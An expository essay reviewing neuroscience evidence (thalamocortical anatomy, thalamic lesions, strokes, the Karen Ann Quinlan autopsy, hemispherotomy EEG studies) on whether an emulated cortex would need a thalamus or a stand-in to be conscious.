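# Thalamocortical loops and whether an emulated cortex needs a thalamus to be conscious

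## The thalamus, its loops with the cortex, and what a cortex-only emulation leaves out

The thalamus is a small paired structure deep in the brain. It exchanges signals with nearly all of the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of tissue that forms the brain's outer surface. Fibres run in both directions between them, forming circuits called thalamocortical loops. Most signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, and for a long time researchers regarded it as little more than a relay. Several theories, however, hold that consciousness, meaning subjective experience of any kind, depends on the loops.

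If a theory of that sort is right, it matters for brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's workings in a computer. Suppose someone emulates every neuron in a human cortex and every connection among those neurons, but nothing below the cortex. The emulation might have experiences much like a person's, it might have them only if a programmer supplied some substitute for the missing thalamic input, or it might have none unless the thalamus itself was emulated too.

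Nobody can build such a cortex-only emulation yet. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that the largest piece of human brain with a synapse-level map as of 2025 was about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, and that proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. But people have to decide early what to include. The cortex is a tempting first target because its circuitry is fairly uniform from region to region, and researchers already run simplified simulations of it, some with a thalamus and some without. The report lists the question of whether one can isolate the cortex as still open, and it does not cover consciousness.

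If the thalamus matters for consciousness, it matters because of its wiring, not its number of neurons. By the usual estimate, which *The uniqueness of the human brain* repeats, the cortex holds about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, holds about 69 billion (Tononi and Koch, 2015, *Consciousness*). That leaves only about a billion for everything else, including the thalamus. The total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found only two studies to base it on and concluded that the true average could be anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. On the usual figures, a cortex-only emulation has only 19%. Yet a model of the cortex and cerebellum would pass easily without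 a thalamus, even though people who lose nearly all of their cerebellum do not complain of any loss of consciousness, as Tononi and Koch note.

### Layers, nuclei and cell types

The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 1 contains few cell bodies but many dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive input. Cells in layers 2 and 3 connect mainly to other parts of the cortex. Layer 4 is the main point of entry for signals from the senses, and layers 5 and 6 send output to the rest of the brain. The pyramidal cells of layer 5 are especially large. Each has one set of dendrites near its body and another, the apical dendrites, that reaches up to layer 1, so it can combine inputs that arrive at the top of the cortex with inputs that arrive deeper down. Dendritic integration theory builds on this and holds that consciousness depends on whether the thalamus lets the upper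 input reach the cell body.

The thalamus consists of at least 30 nuclei, or groups of neurons. In *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024) sort the neurons that project to the cortex into two types. Core cells send precise, strong input to the middle layers of a small cortical area. Their synapses produce large, fast responses, so neuroscientists call them drivers, meaning that they carry the message. Matrix cells send diffuse input to the top and deep layers of many areas at once. Their effects are weaker and more graded, and they count as modulators, which adjust how cortical cells respond to other input. Core cells usually contain the protein parvalbumin and matrix cells the protein calbindin, so anatomists can tell them apart by staining.

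Thalamic nuclei also differ in where they get their driving input. Sensory relays, or first-order nuclei, receive it from the sense organs or other structures below the cortex, while higher-order nuclei receive it mainly from the cortex. Core cells predominate in the sensory relays, and matrix cells predominate in the intralaminar nuclei, a higher-order group that includes the central lateral and centromedian nuclei. The centromedian nucleus is an exception to the matrix pattern because it is rich in parvalbumin. The intralaminar nuclei make up the central thalamus, the usual target of electrical stimulation used to restore consciousness.

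The two classifications do not map neatly onto each other, and most nuclei contain both cell types. *Morphological diversity of single neurons in molecularly defined cell types* reports that 79% of the neurons reconstructed outside the sensory and motor relays had long branches in layer 1, as expected of matrix cells, but their shapes varied widely. Some higher-order cells also do more than modulate. In *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, Koster and Mo (2026) describe a higher-order nucleus for touch that drives one cortical area and modulates another, and single cells there appear to do both through different synapses on different branches. A plan to replace "the matrix input" with a uniform signal would therefore rest on a simplification.

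One thalamic nucleus, the reticular nucleus, sends nothing to the cortex. It is a thin shell of inhibitory neurons around the rest of the thalamus. Fibres running in either direction between the thalamus and cortex excite it as they pass through, and it inhibits a broader set of thalamic cells than the set that excited it. Whyte and colleagues suggest that this damps thalamic activity and may help select some signals over others.

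The cortex returns signals to the thalamus by two routes. Layer-5 cells drive the higher-order nuclei through large synapses near the thalamic cell body. Their axons also branch to movement-related targets such as the spinal cord but make no contacts in the reticular nucleus, according to *Cortical layer with no known function*. Layer-6 cells modulate the thalamus through smaller synapses, and their axons branch to the reticular nucleus on the way. A modelling paper, *Compensating for thalamocortical synaptic loss in Alzheimer's disease*, puts the number of fibres from cortex to thalamus at about ten times the number that run the other way.

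### A visual signal's path through the loop

The circuit is easier to follow with a single signal in mind.

1. Light strikes the retina, and retinal fibres carry a signal to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the sensory relay for vision.
2. Core cells in that nucleus excite layer 4 of the primary visual cortex.
3. Layer-4 cells excite cells in layers 2, 3 and 6. The layer-6 cells project back to the part of the thalamus that supplied them, and excite the reticular nucleus as they do so. This closes a short reciprocal loop, which can turn the incoming signal up or down.
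4. Layer-2 and layer-3 cells excite layer-5 cells. Some layer-5 cells send the signal straight on to other visual areas. A largely separate population sends it down to the pulvinar, a large higher-order nucleus.
5. Pulvinar cells excite the higher visual areas, again through strong driving synapses. These areas therefore receive signals from the primary visual cortex by two routes, one direct and one through the thalamus.
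6. Layer-5 cells in the higher areas drive the pulvinar in turn. Its fibres back to the primary visual cortex end mostly in the top and deep layers, where their effect is to modulate.

The evidence for steps 4 to 6 comes mostly from mice. Koster and Mo think the arrangement holds across species, but they note that no one has yet isolated a complete pathway of this kind in a behaving animal, because fibres from both deep layers run side by side into the same nuclei. In the Alzheimer's model, a signal takes 1 millisecond to travel up to the cortex and 5 to travel back down. Counting only this travel time, it could go around the loop many times in the tenth of a second or more that a visual percept takes to form.

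A cortex-only emulation would keep the direct route in step 4 and all the wiring within each area. It would lose the retinal signal, every path through the pulvinar, the modulating input to layers 1 and 5, and inhibition from the reticular nucleus. It would also lose the bottleneck created by the thalamus, which has orders of magnitude fewer cells than the cortex, so many cortical neurons converge on few thalamic ones. Whyte and colleagues argue that this forces the thalamus to compress cortical activity before sending a simpler version back to the cortex.

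A cortex-only emulation would leave out more than the thalamus. The cerebellum and the basal ganglia, a set of structures involved in selecting actions, send signals to the cortex largely through the thalamus. Cells in the brainstem and hypothalamus control the release of noradrenaline, acetylcholine, serotonin and dopamine across the cortex, and these chemicals make neurons more excitable during waking. If the emulation fell silent, the missing thalamus would be only one possible cause.

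### State, content and being awake

Researchers distinguish the state of consciousness, meaning whether and how fully a creature is conscious, from its content, meaning what the creature is conscious of. The thalamus could matter to either. In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) give dreaming, deep sleep and anaesthesia as examples of states, and a dog, an itch or the taste of coconut as examples of content. In ordinary life, they write, the two occur together, since nobody tastes coconut while unconscious, and a healthy person who is conscious is conscious of something. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) divides state further into simply being conscious and the background condition, such as dreaming or hypnosis, in which one is conscious.

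Wakefulness and awareness can also occur without each other. Wakefulness means having open eyes and a responsive body, while awareness means having experience. A vivid dreamer is aware but asleep. A sleepwalker may move and speak but quite possibly experience nothing. During an absence seizure, a brief epileptic episode, a person stares into space with no visible drop in arousal but is not conscious. The literature does not always separate the two. Whyte and colleagues define conscious state partly by an organism's level of arousal, so evidence that the thalamus controls "state" in their sense may concern wakefulness, awareness or both. For an emulation, only awareness is at issue, because a model that never went through a cycle of sleep and waking could still, for all anyone knows, have experiences.

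An emulation could also fail only partially. A cortex with no visual input might resemble a blind person's, conscious but without sight. A different failure would leave its areas active but unable to combine their activity into any experience. Showing that the thalamus has a role in vision therefore does not by itself show that it has a role in being conscious at all.

### Emulation and the missing input

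The term "emulation" has a fairly exact meaning, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out in *Whole Brain Emulation*. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. Their formal version describes a system by its state *x*, its input *I* and its output *O*:

*x*(t+1) = *f*(*I*(t), *x*(t)),  *O*(t) = *g*(*x*(t)).

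Here *f* is the rule that turns the current state and input into the next state, and *g* is the rule that produces the output. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same output, within some tolerance, for the same input and starting state. It emulates the first if its update rule is also *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

When the definition is applied to a cortex alone, the state *x* covers every cortical neuron and synapse, and *O* is the activity on fibres that leave the cortex. Everything the thalamus contributes enters through *I*. Even an engineer who got *f* exactly right would still have to decide what *I* should be at every step. Setting *I* to zero would faithfully emulate a cortex cut off from the rest of the brain, which is a very unusual condition for a cortex.

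There are two other ways to fill the gap. An open-loop stand-in supplies an *I* that takes no account of what the cortex is doing, such as steady background excitation or a recording of thalamic activity on replay. A closed-loop stand-in has a state of its own, *y*, and responds to the cortex:

*y*(t+1) = *k*(*O*(t), *s*(t), *y*(t)),  *I*(t) = *h*(*y*(t)),

where *s* is whatever comes in from the senses. If *k* and *h* describe every thalamic neuron, the model simply includes a thalamus. If they describe a few hundred summary variables, it includes a stand-in. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this sort of economy, since they note that an emulation might use different levels of detail in different parts of a system. They also note that what counts as a "relevant property", one the emulation has to preserve, depends on what one wants the emulation to achieve. If the aim is consciousness, whether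 the details of the thalamus are relevant properties is precisely the point in dispute.

All of this assumes that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a whole brain would be conscious, which Tononi and Koch deny. On their theory, a conventional digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a perfect model of a human brain, so adding a thalamus to an emulated cortex would not help.

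### Enabling conditions and constituents

Even if people never have experiences without a working thalamus, that would not settle whether an emulation needs one. Tononi and Koch observe that the heart must beat and supply the brain with oxygenated blood for any experience to occur. People lose consciousness within seconds when their heart stops. Yet few would conclude that an emulated brain needs a detailed emulated heart, because emulated neurons do not run out of oxygen unless someone programs them to. The heart is an enabling condition of human consciousness, which must be in place for consciousness to occur, rather than a constituent, which is part of what consciousness consists in.

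Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, use "constituent" more strictly, for a physical state identical with consciousness, in the way that water is H2O. In the looser sense, the thalamus would be a constituent if it were to consciousness roughly what hydrogen is to water, an ingredient that is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Chalmers distinguishes the core of a neural correlate from the background conditions that let the core function, and remarks that almost nobody thinks a thalamic nucleus would be conscious if a surgeon cut it out, put it in a jar and set it into the right state. A cortex-only emulation isolates the cortex in a similar way.

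A thought experiment can help separate the prerequisites of consciousness from its true correlates. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* counts a brain event as a mere prerequisite for an experience if the experience would be the same even if its neural substrate arose without that event. *The measurement of consciousness* applies a similar idea to machines, arguing that if someone built the true correlates into an artificial system and left out the prerequisites, consciousness would still accompany them. An emulation that produced normal cortical activity without a thalamus would come close to performing this test.

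It is hard to tell from ordinary evidence whether a brain structure is an enabling condition for consciousness or a constituent of it. Destroying either one abolishes consciousness, and both correlate reliably with it. As Miller has argued, a neural correlate of a conscious state need not be constitutive of that state. It doesn't help to treat the state of being conscious as an enabling condition and only particular contents as consciousness itself, as *The No-Report Paradigm* comes close to doing. A thalamus that controls the state would then be merely enabling by definition, regardless of the evidence.

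The heart comparison is also limited, because the heart supplies much the same thing whether a person sees red or green, whereas thalamic input changes from moment to moment, differs between cortical areas and depends on what the cortex has just done. Even if the thalamus is only an enabling condition for consciousness, it could still be hard to replace.

### Three possible answers

On one view, consciousness doesn't need a thalamus. The cortex can produce the relevant activity by itself, and the thalamus serves the living brain by delivering sensory signals and keeping it awake. Clear signs of awareness in people with no functioning thalamus would support this view, as would a cortex that kept up the kind of activity associated with waking experience after losing all thalamic input. If awareness or this activity disappeared, that would be weaker evidence against the view, because surgery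 and disease rarely remove the thalamus without also disturbing the blood supply, the arousal chemicals or neighbouring fibres.

**A stand-in suffices.** On this view, the cortex needs thalamic signals, but their source makes no difference. The best support would come from cases where something artificial did the thalamus's job, for instance if drugs or electrodes acting on the cortex restored awareness after thalamic input had stopped. If steady excitation were enough, an open-loop stand-in would do and would be nearly trivial to engineer. If the input had to follow cortical activity closely, with the right timing in the right areas, the stand-in would have to be closed-loop and might end up little different from a model thalamus. The state of consciousness and its contents could also have different requirements, with a crude signal enough for some experience but a far better one necessary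 for normal vision.

**The thalamus itself is needed.** An emulation would then have to model the thalamus in about as much detail as the cortex. This answer has a practical version and a stronger one. In the practical version, thalamic processing is too intricate for any simplified substitute to make the cortex behave normally. Experiments could support this by showing that thalamic neurons carry information about experience that the cortex cannot generate on its own, or that every simplified substitute fails.

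The stronger version holds that thalamic activity is part of experience itself, so even a perfect stand-in for the thalamus would leave something out. Behavioural experiments cannot test this claim, because if a stand-in gave the cortex exactly the input a real thalamus would have given, the update rule *f* would produce exactly the same cortical activity, and so the same speech and the same sincere reports of seeing red. Judging whether those reports were true would require a theory of what consciousness is. Data could bear on the question only indirectly, by raising or lowering confidence in theories that treat thalamic activity as part of experience.

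## What happens when the thalamus is destroyed or the cortex is cut off

The most direct test of whether the cortex can manage without a thalamus is to remove the thalamus. Researchers have done this in cats and rats, and strokes and oxygen loss have damaged it less precisely in people. Surgeons treating epilepsy have also cut large regions of cortex off from everything beneath them. An animal with almost no thalamus still wakes and moves about, and its cortex eventually returns to a nearly normal waking rhythm. But a region of cortex with no input from below produces slow waves, the large alternations of activity and silence typical of deep sleep, and can keep producing them for years.

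Nearly all of this evidence comes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or on the cortex itself. In an alert animal, cortical neurons fire out of step with one another, so the EEG is small and fast. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons stop and restart firing together about once a second, producing slow waves. Physiologists therefore take a small, fast EEG as a sign of wakefulness. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022), which reviews the experiments, calls this sign imperfect, and it is even weaker as a sign of experience.

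### Animals with almost no thalamus

The idea that waking depends on the thalamus owes much to the physiologist Horace Magoun and his colleagues. They found a zone, running from the bottom of the brainstem up to the thalamus, where electrical stimulation gave cats a waking EEG, and they proposed that the brainstem wakes the cortex through the thalamus. But a result in one of the papers behind this proposal fits it poorly. After the researchers destroyed all of a cat's thalamus except the part nearest the back and the midline, the EEG slowed, but stimulating the brainstem could still speed it up.

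Jaime Villablanca later removed more, suctioning out the whole thalamus of cats except for the lateral geniculate bodies, which relay vision. These "athalamic" cats were awake and moving after one to three days, but a normal waking EEG did not reappear for ten days. This gap of about a week suggests that movement is a poor guide to what the cortex is doing.

Suction also destroys any fibres running through the area. Fuller and colleagues (2011) avoided this in rats by injecting ibotenic acid, a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares passing fibres. They destroyed all of the thalamus except scraps at its outer edge and back. According to Grady and colleagues, the rats spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake, and their EEG was largely normal. The one clear loss was of sleep spindles, short bursts of faster waves in ordinary sleep. Spindles originate in the thalamus, so their disappearance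 helps confirm that the lesions worked.

Less drastic experiments support the same conclusion. Killing cells in the lateral thalamus on one side had no effect on the EEG. Activating the thalamus's excitatory neurons in mice, using a drug that acts on engineered receptors, did not keep the mice awake longer. Stimulating a few thalamic nuclei near the midline does rouse animals, so the thalamus can promote wakefulness even though it does not seem to be necessary for it.

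### The basal forebrain as a second route

If the brainstem can wake the cortex without the thalamus, its signals must reach the cortex by another route. The main candidates pass through the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain, a group of nuclei on the underside of the brain whose fibres run directly to the cortex.

One experiment compared the basal forebrain with the thalamus in rats lightly anaesthetised with urethane. Researchers stimulated the brainstem, which gave the cortex a waking EEG, then infused lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing, into one structure or the other. The cortex went back to sleep-like rhythms when lidocaine was in the basal forebrain, but stimulation still produced long-lasting activation when it was in the thalamus. The design is attractive because only the site of the block changed. However, the rats were anaesthetised throughout, and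 the thalamus is a large target, so the drug may not have silenced all of it.

Other evidence supports a role for the basal forebrain. Electrically stimulating it can produce a waking EEG in cats made comatose by a cut through the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem. In mice, activating its inhibitory neurons greatly increases time awake, and inhibiting the same cells reduces it by 30%. But the basal forebrain does not look indispensable either. Extensive damage to it slows the EEG on the same side of the brain, and after more selective damage animals make up less of their lost sleep but can still stay awake. Grady and colleagues know of only one report of coma after basal forebrain lesions, in rats given a toxin that killed neurons indiscriminately when the same researchers used it in the brainstem.

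The upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small lesion causes coma. Above it, several pathways seem to run in parallel, so damage to any one may have a modest effect because the others compensate.

### Strokes in the human thalamus

Researchers can't remove a person's thalamus as an experiment, but strokes sometimes destroy part of it. Hindman and colleagues (2018) studied patients' level of consciousness during the first 12 hours after a thalamic stroke. Damage near the back and middle of the thalamus was associated with mildly reduced arousal. Only four patients fell into a coma or stupor (a state from which only vigorous stimulation can rouse someone), and in all four the damage extended into the brainstem.

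Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on separate data in *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*. In 15 years of intensive-care records from a Finnish hospital, they found nine patients with strokes involving the thalamus who had fallen into coma or stupor within 12 hours, with no other explanation. Five woke up after doctors reopened the blocked artery, even though scans showed permanent damage to part of the thalamus. The other four remained in coma or stupor, and their damage reached the brainstem. All four lesions covered a small brainstem region that was intact in the five who woke and in 500 stroke patients who had never lost consciousness.

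Among those 500, 22 had strokes confined to the thalamus, and only one was unusually sleepy. However, Jaakkola and colleagues recruited the comparison group from patients who were able and willing to take part, and most had very mild strokes. These cases show that a small thalamic lesion rarely causes a coma, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of losing the whole thalamus.

Some neurologists still think that a purely thalamic stroke can cause coma. Toker and Monti (2025), in *Different diseases, same circuits*, point to the artery of Percheron, a single vessel that in some people supplies the middle of the thalamus on both sides. Blocking it often causes coma, and they cite scans suggesting that this can happen even when the midbrain, directly below the thalamus, is spared. Jaakkola and colleagues argue that in practically all reported cases of this kind, the damage probably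 extended into the brainstem. The disagreement is largely about how well a scan can rule out a small midbrain injury. On either view, coma after a purely thalamic stroke is rare.

### Awake with no sign of awareness

Jaakkola and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied arousal, and that the thalamus may still be important for awareness. The vegetative state is relevant here because patients in it open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Autopsies commonly find dead neurons throughout the thalamus, whether the original cause was lack of oxygen or a head injury (Hazell, 2016, *The Vegetative State and Stem Cells*). The cortex does not always show widespread loss. Within the thalamus, the central nuclei are badly damaged after head injury. Neuron loss in the front intralaminar nuclei is associated with moderate disability, while vegetative patients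 and minimally conscious patients, who show faint or intermittent signs of awareness, often have loss further back as well.

The best-known case is Karen Ann Quinlan. In 1975, at age 21, she accidentally took sedatives with alcohol, and her heart and breathing stopped. Doctors revived her, but she never showed awareness again. Her parents won the legal right to have her ventilator removed, and she lived without it until an infection killed her ten years after the cardiac arrest. She had clear cycles of sleep and waking. In the first six months, her waking EEG was mostly low-voltage fast activity, broadly the kind that a waking cortex produces.

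Kinney, Korein and colleagues (1994) examined her brain in *Neuropathological Findings in the Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, cutting the central part into slices 0.02 millimetres thick and reconstructing the damage in three dimensions. The worst damage was in the thalamus, not in the cortex as they had expected. Most of the large nuclei connected with the association cortex, which handles functions beyond basic sensation and movement, had severe losses, as did most of the intralaminar nuclei and much of the reticular nucleus. A few nuclei near the midline were almost untouched, and the pulvinar still contained islands of living cells. The cortex had severe scars along the top of the brain towards the back and in the primary visual area, but elsewhere it had only tiny scars and no other obvious loss of neurons. The parts of the brainstem that control arousal were almost entirely intact, as were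 the basal forebrain and most of the hypothalamus.

Kinney and colleagues conclude that the thalamus is critical for thought and awareness but perhaps not for arousal. They say that thalamic damage alone probably did not cause her condition, since the parietal damage would have affected attention and her cerebellum was also badly scarred. But they note that such damage outside the thalamus does not normally cause a global loss of awareness. They also cite patients with tumours, strokes or degeneration confined to the thalamus on both sides who developed a dementia indistinguishable from that of widespread cortical disease. These cases show that the thalamus matters a great deal for thinking, but they are weaker evidence that it is needed for consciousness, because people with dementia are usually conscious.

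The autopsy also has a technical weakness, because Kinney and colleagues judged cell loss by eye instead of counting cells. Havton, Ohara and colleagues objected to this in *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, an exchange of letters about the report. An experienced examiner will notice a nucleus with hardly any neurons left, but could easily miss a moderate loss spread evenly across the cortex. This matters because the case depends on the thalamus being much more damaged than the cortex.

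Thalamic cell death might also result from the injury that removed awareness, rather than being what removed it. Head injuries often tear long fibres throughout the white matter, and Hazell cites studies that found such damage in 70 to 80% of the brains examined. Neurons tend to die when they lose their connections, and Toker and Monti explain that the central thalamus is especially vulnerable because its connections are so widespread. In a patient with a ruined thalamus and a normal-looking cortex, the cortex may therefore have lost many of its other connections too.

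Lutkenhoff (2015) used MRI scans of 143 living patients with disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury to relate tissue loss to behaviour. Loss in the thalamus was associated with less wilful behaviour, such as following a command. Lower arousal was associated with loss outside the thalamus, in structures such as the basal ganglia and basal forebrain. This supports the split that Kinney and colleagues proposed, in many more patients. But wilful behaviour requires hearing, understanding and movement as well as awareness, and thalamic damage can impair all of these. The results were different for the perturbational complexity index, which depends less on behaviour. It scores how complex the cortex's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse, and researchers use it as a marker of consciousness. Toker and Monti cite a study in which low scores were associated with shrinkage of the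 globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, but not of the thalamus.

Scans that measure the thalamus as a whole may hide differences between its parts. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (2026) links unconsciousness from injury and unconsciousness from drugs to different parts of the thalamus, and notes that few earlier human studies had distinguished between its nuclei.

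Whichever structure is damaged, patients who show no sign of awareness may still be aware. Doctors who do not use a standardised scale may misdiagnose up to 40% of cases, and about a quarter of patients who do not respond outwardly can follow instructions in ways that only brain scans or EEG detect. Some of the patients whose thalamic damage seems to show that awareness depends on the thalamus may therefore have been aware.

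### Cortex with no input from below

Researchers can isolate a slab of cortex in a living animal by cutting the tissue around and beneath it while leaving its blood supply intact. Very small slabs still produce bursts of activity between long silences, and larger ones produce continuous slow waves. Thin slices of cortex in a dish behave similarly. According to *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response* (2013), neurons in a fully isolated slab typically sit at about −70 millivolts, and the slab's dominant rhythm is about one cycle per second. Connected neurons in a waking animal average between −65 and −55 millivolts, and the dominant rhythm is 8 to 12 cycles per second. Neurons fire when their voltage rises past a threshold above these values, so isolated neurons need a larger rise to fire.

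Partial disconnection can have the same effect locally. When an injury damages the white matter that links a patch of cortex to the rest of the brain, slow waves can appear over that patch while the person is awake. The physiologist William Grey Walter recorded such waves over brain lesions nearly a century ago and named them delta waves, a term that most people now associate with sleep.

Experiments that silence only the thalamus come closer to isolating its contribution, but their results at first seemed to conflict. Mircea Steriade and colleagues found that removing the thalamus in anaesthetised cats left the cortex's slow waves unchanged. Timofeev, Lemieux and colleagues later used the same kind of preparation and found that inactivating the thalamus made the waves less frequent and less synchronised across neurons, and reduced the fast activity superimposed on them. In some recordings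 the slow waves almost disappeared. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* (2016) attributes the difference to timing. Steriade's group recorded two days after the lesion, whereas Lemieux's recorded continuously from before the inactivation. The waves were still less frequent 12 hours after the inactivation but had returned to their usual rate within 30 hours.

Lemieux (2014) concludes in *The slow oscillation as an intrinsic and emergent property of the neocortex* that the thalamus is crucial for starting and spreading the active phase of each wave in an intact brain, but that the cortex can restore the rhythm by itself after losing its inputs. Although this was a sleep rhythm in an anaesthetised animal, the recovery matters for interpreting every lesion experiment, because a cortex studied two or ten days after the operation has had time to adapt. Some slow adjustment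 within the cortex presumably accounts for the recovery. An emulation that copied the wiring of a normal cortex and started it up without thalamic input would resemble a cat in the first few hours after the operation. It would come to resemble Villablanca's or Fuller's animals only if the model included whatever processes let a real cortex adapt.

### A disconnected hemisphere in an awake child

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, in which they disconnect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, and leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The healthy hemisphere stays connected, so the patient wakes up, talks and goes on with life. Researchers can't question the disconnected hemisphere because it has no pathway for hearing or for moving muscles.

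In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after this surgery. The operation had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side in the other three. The later recordings came seven months to nearly three years after the operation. The researchers excluded stretches with epileptic discharges and kept several minutes of quiet wakefulness from each child.

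The surgery cuts every fibre between the isolated cortex and the thalamus, so no core or matrix input remains and no loop survives. But it also cuts the connections with the brainstem, the basal ganglia and the other hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues describe the isolation from subcortical structures as complete, though they do not list the basal forebrain separately. The one exception is that in some patients, fibres from the olfactory bulb still carry smell signals to the isolated cortex.

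Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the EEG drops off as frequency rises. Apart from peaks at particular rhythms, the power *P* at frequency *f* roughly follows

*P*(*f*) ≈ *C* · *f*^β,

where *C* is a constant and β, the exponent, is negative. A more negative β means that slow activity accounts for more of the total. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relationship is a straight line with slope β, so the researchers could estimate it by fitting a line after leaving out the peaks. Earlier studies had found that β becomes more negative in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. It stays closer to its waking value when people dream under ketamine, although they are unresponsive.

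After surgery, β became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. It fell between the values that 44 healthy children had in the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep, while β in the connected hemisphere was close to their waking values. Nine of the ten isolated regions lay wholly outside the healthy children's waking range. Power between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second also rose in all ten.

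Yet the isolated cortex behaved differently from a sleeping one. It had no spindles, as expected without a thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer. Colombo and colleagues suggest that thalamic input normally synchronises the waves across the cortex.

They attribute the slowing mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex, because the healthy hemisphere also lost its connections with the other side and did not slow significantly. This is reasonable, but a sample of ten leaves some room for doubt. Slow-wave power also rose in nine of the ten healthy hemispheres, although the average rise was too small and variable to reach significance. The isolated cortex was also abnormal before surgery, when its exponent already lay between those of waking and light sleep, perhaps because of malformations, scarring or the epilepsy itself. The large change after the operation is still hard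 to explain without the disconnection.

Colombo and colleagues infer "absent or reduced awareness" in the isolated cortex, but call the inference provisional. People woken from non-REM sleep often report dreams or other experiences, though in a recent survey they reported no experience about 70% of the time after waking from its deepest stage. The type of slow wave also seems to matter. Reports of dreaming are associated with large, steep waves that occur across the whole cortex at once, probably because of arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, while reports of no experience are associated with small, shallow, local waves. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the small ones, but scalp recordings with only 19 electrodes cannot confirm this.

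However, children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are plainly conscious despite very prominent slow waves. A study using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, also found that networks active during daydreaming stayed coordinated in disconnected hemispheres. Its researchers suggested that such a hemisphere might be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nobody else could ever detect. But those networks can also stay coordinated under anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so the finding is weak evidence that the hemisphere is conscious. The electrical evidence seems stronger to me than the blood-flow evidence, but neither is direct.

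### Which input from below?

The experiments differ in what they leave connected to the cortex.

| Procedure | Input from below that remained | Cortical EEG afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus sucked out, cats | Visual relay and all routes outside the thalamus | Normal waking pattern after ten days or more |
| Thalamic cells killed, rats | Edges of the thalamus and all routes outside it | Largely normal, but no spindles |
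| Basal forebrain damaged, various animals | Thalamus, hypothalamus, brainstem | Slower, though the animals usually stay awake |
| Midbrain cut through, cats | Thalamus, hypothalamus, basal forebrain | Slow at first; later, slow and fast patterns alternate |
| Hemispherotomy, children | None, or only fibres for smell | Sleep-like slow waves for months or years |

Frédéric Bremer, who introduced the operation of severing a cat's midbrain, saw only a sleep-like EEG and concluded that the cortex needs a steady flow of signals from the senses to stay awake. But he recorded soon after the cut. Villablanca (1962), in *Electroencephalogram in the permanently isolated forebrain of the cat*, kept such cats alive longer and found that the cortex went back to alternating between slow, sleep-like activity and fast, waking activity. So the brainstem, the one place where a small lesion causes coma, is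 not necessary for a waking rhythm in the long run, provided the structures between it and the cortex survive.

Fuller's rats still left slow waves after their thalamus was destroyed, but the disconnected hemispheres did not look awake. This suggests that the cortex needs some input from below, which need not come from the thalamus. The thalamus may still contribute. Animals with a damaged basal forebrain usually stay awake too, so the routes into the cortex may partly substitute for one another, and none of these experiments left the cortex with the thalamus as its only input.

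It is unclear whether this conclusion applies to consciousness. Grady and colleagues report only the cats' and rats' movement, sleeping and waking, and EEG. Movement and waking are weak evidence of consciousness, since Kinney and colleagues cite vegetative patients who had sleep-wake cycles with almost no cortex left. EEG does measure cortical activity, but Quinlan's showed fast activity while she gave no sign of awareness. Her case is roughly what one would expect if a cortex without an intact thalamus could be active and still have no experience, but the damage to the rest of her brain could also explain it. A better test would be whether an animal without a thalamus can do something that requires a working cortex and, in humans, accompanies awareness.

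Surviving scraps of thalamus also make these cases harder to interpret, because matrix cells reach so widely that a few survivors might have a disproportionate influence. In Magoun's cats, the surviving tissue at the back and near the midline was close to the region where Hindman and colleagues found that damage reduces arousal. Kinney and colleagues allow that the neurons left in Quinlan's intralaminar and reticular nuclei may have helped to keep her awake. Villablanca's cats are harder to explain this way because they kept the relay for vision, and Fuller's rats kept different scraps again. Anyone who holds that the thalamus is necessary would have to suppose that quite different remnants did the same job. That is possible, especially after weeks of adaptation, but it makes the claim harder to test because lesions are rarely complete.

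The hemispherotomy results are hard to interpret because the isolated cortex loses both the thalamus and the fibres that deliver noradrenaline, acetylcholine and the other arousal chemicals. Colombo and colleagues note that falling levels of these chemicals bring on slow waves in ordinary sleep, and that inactivating the thalamus can also produce them. Their data cannot separate the two causes, or show whether waking activity would replace the slow waves if the cortex got back only the chemicals, or only steady excitation that carried no information.

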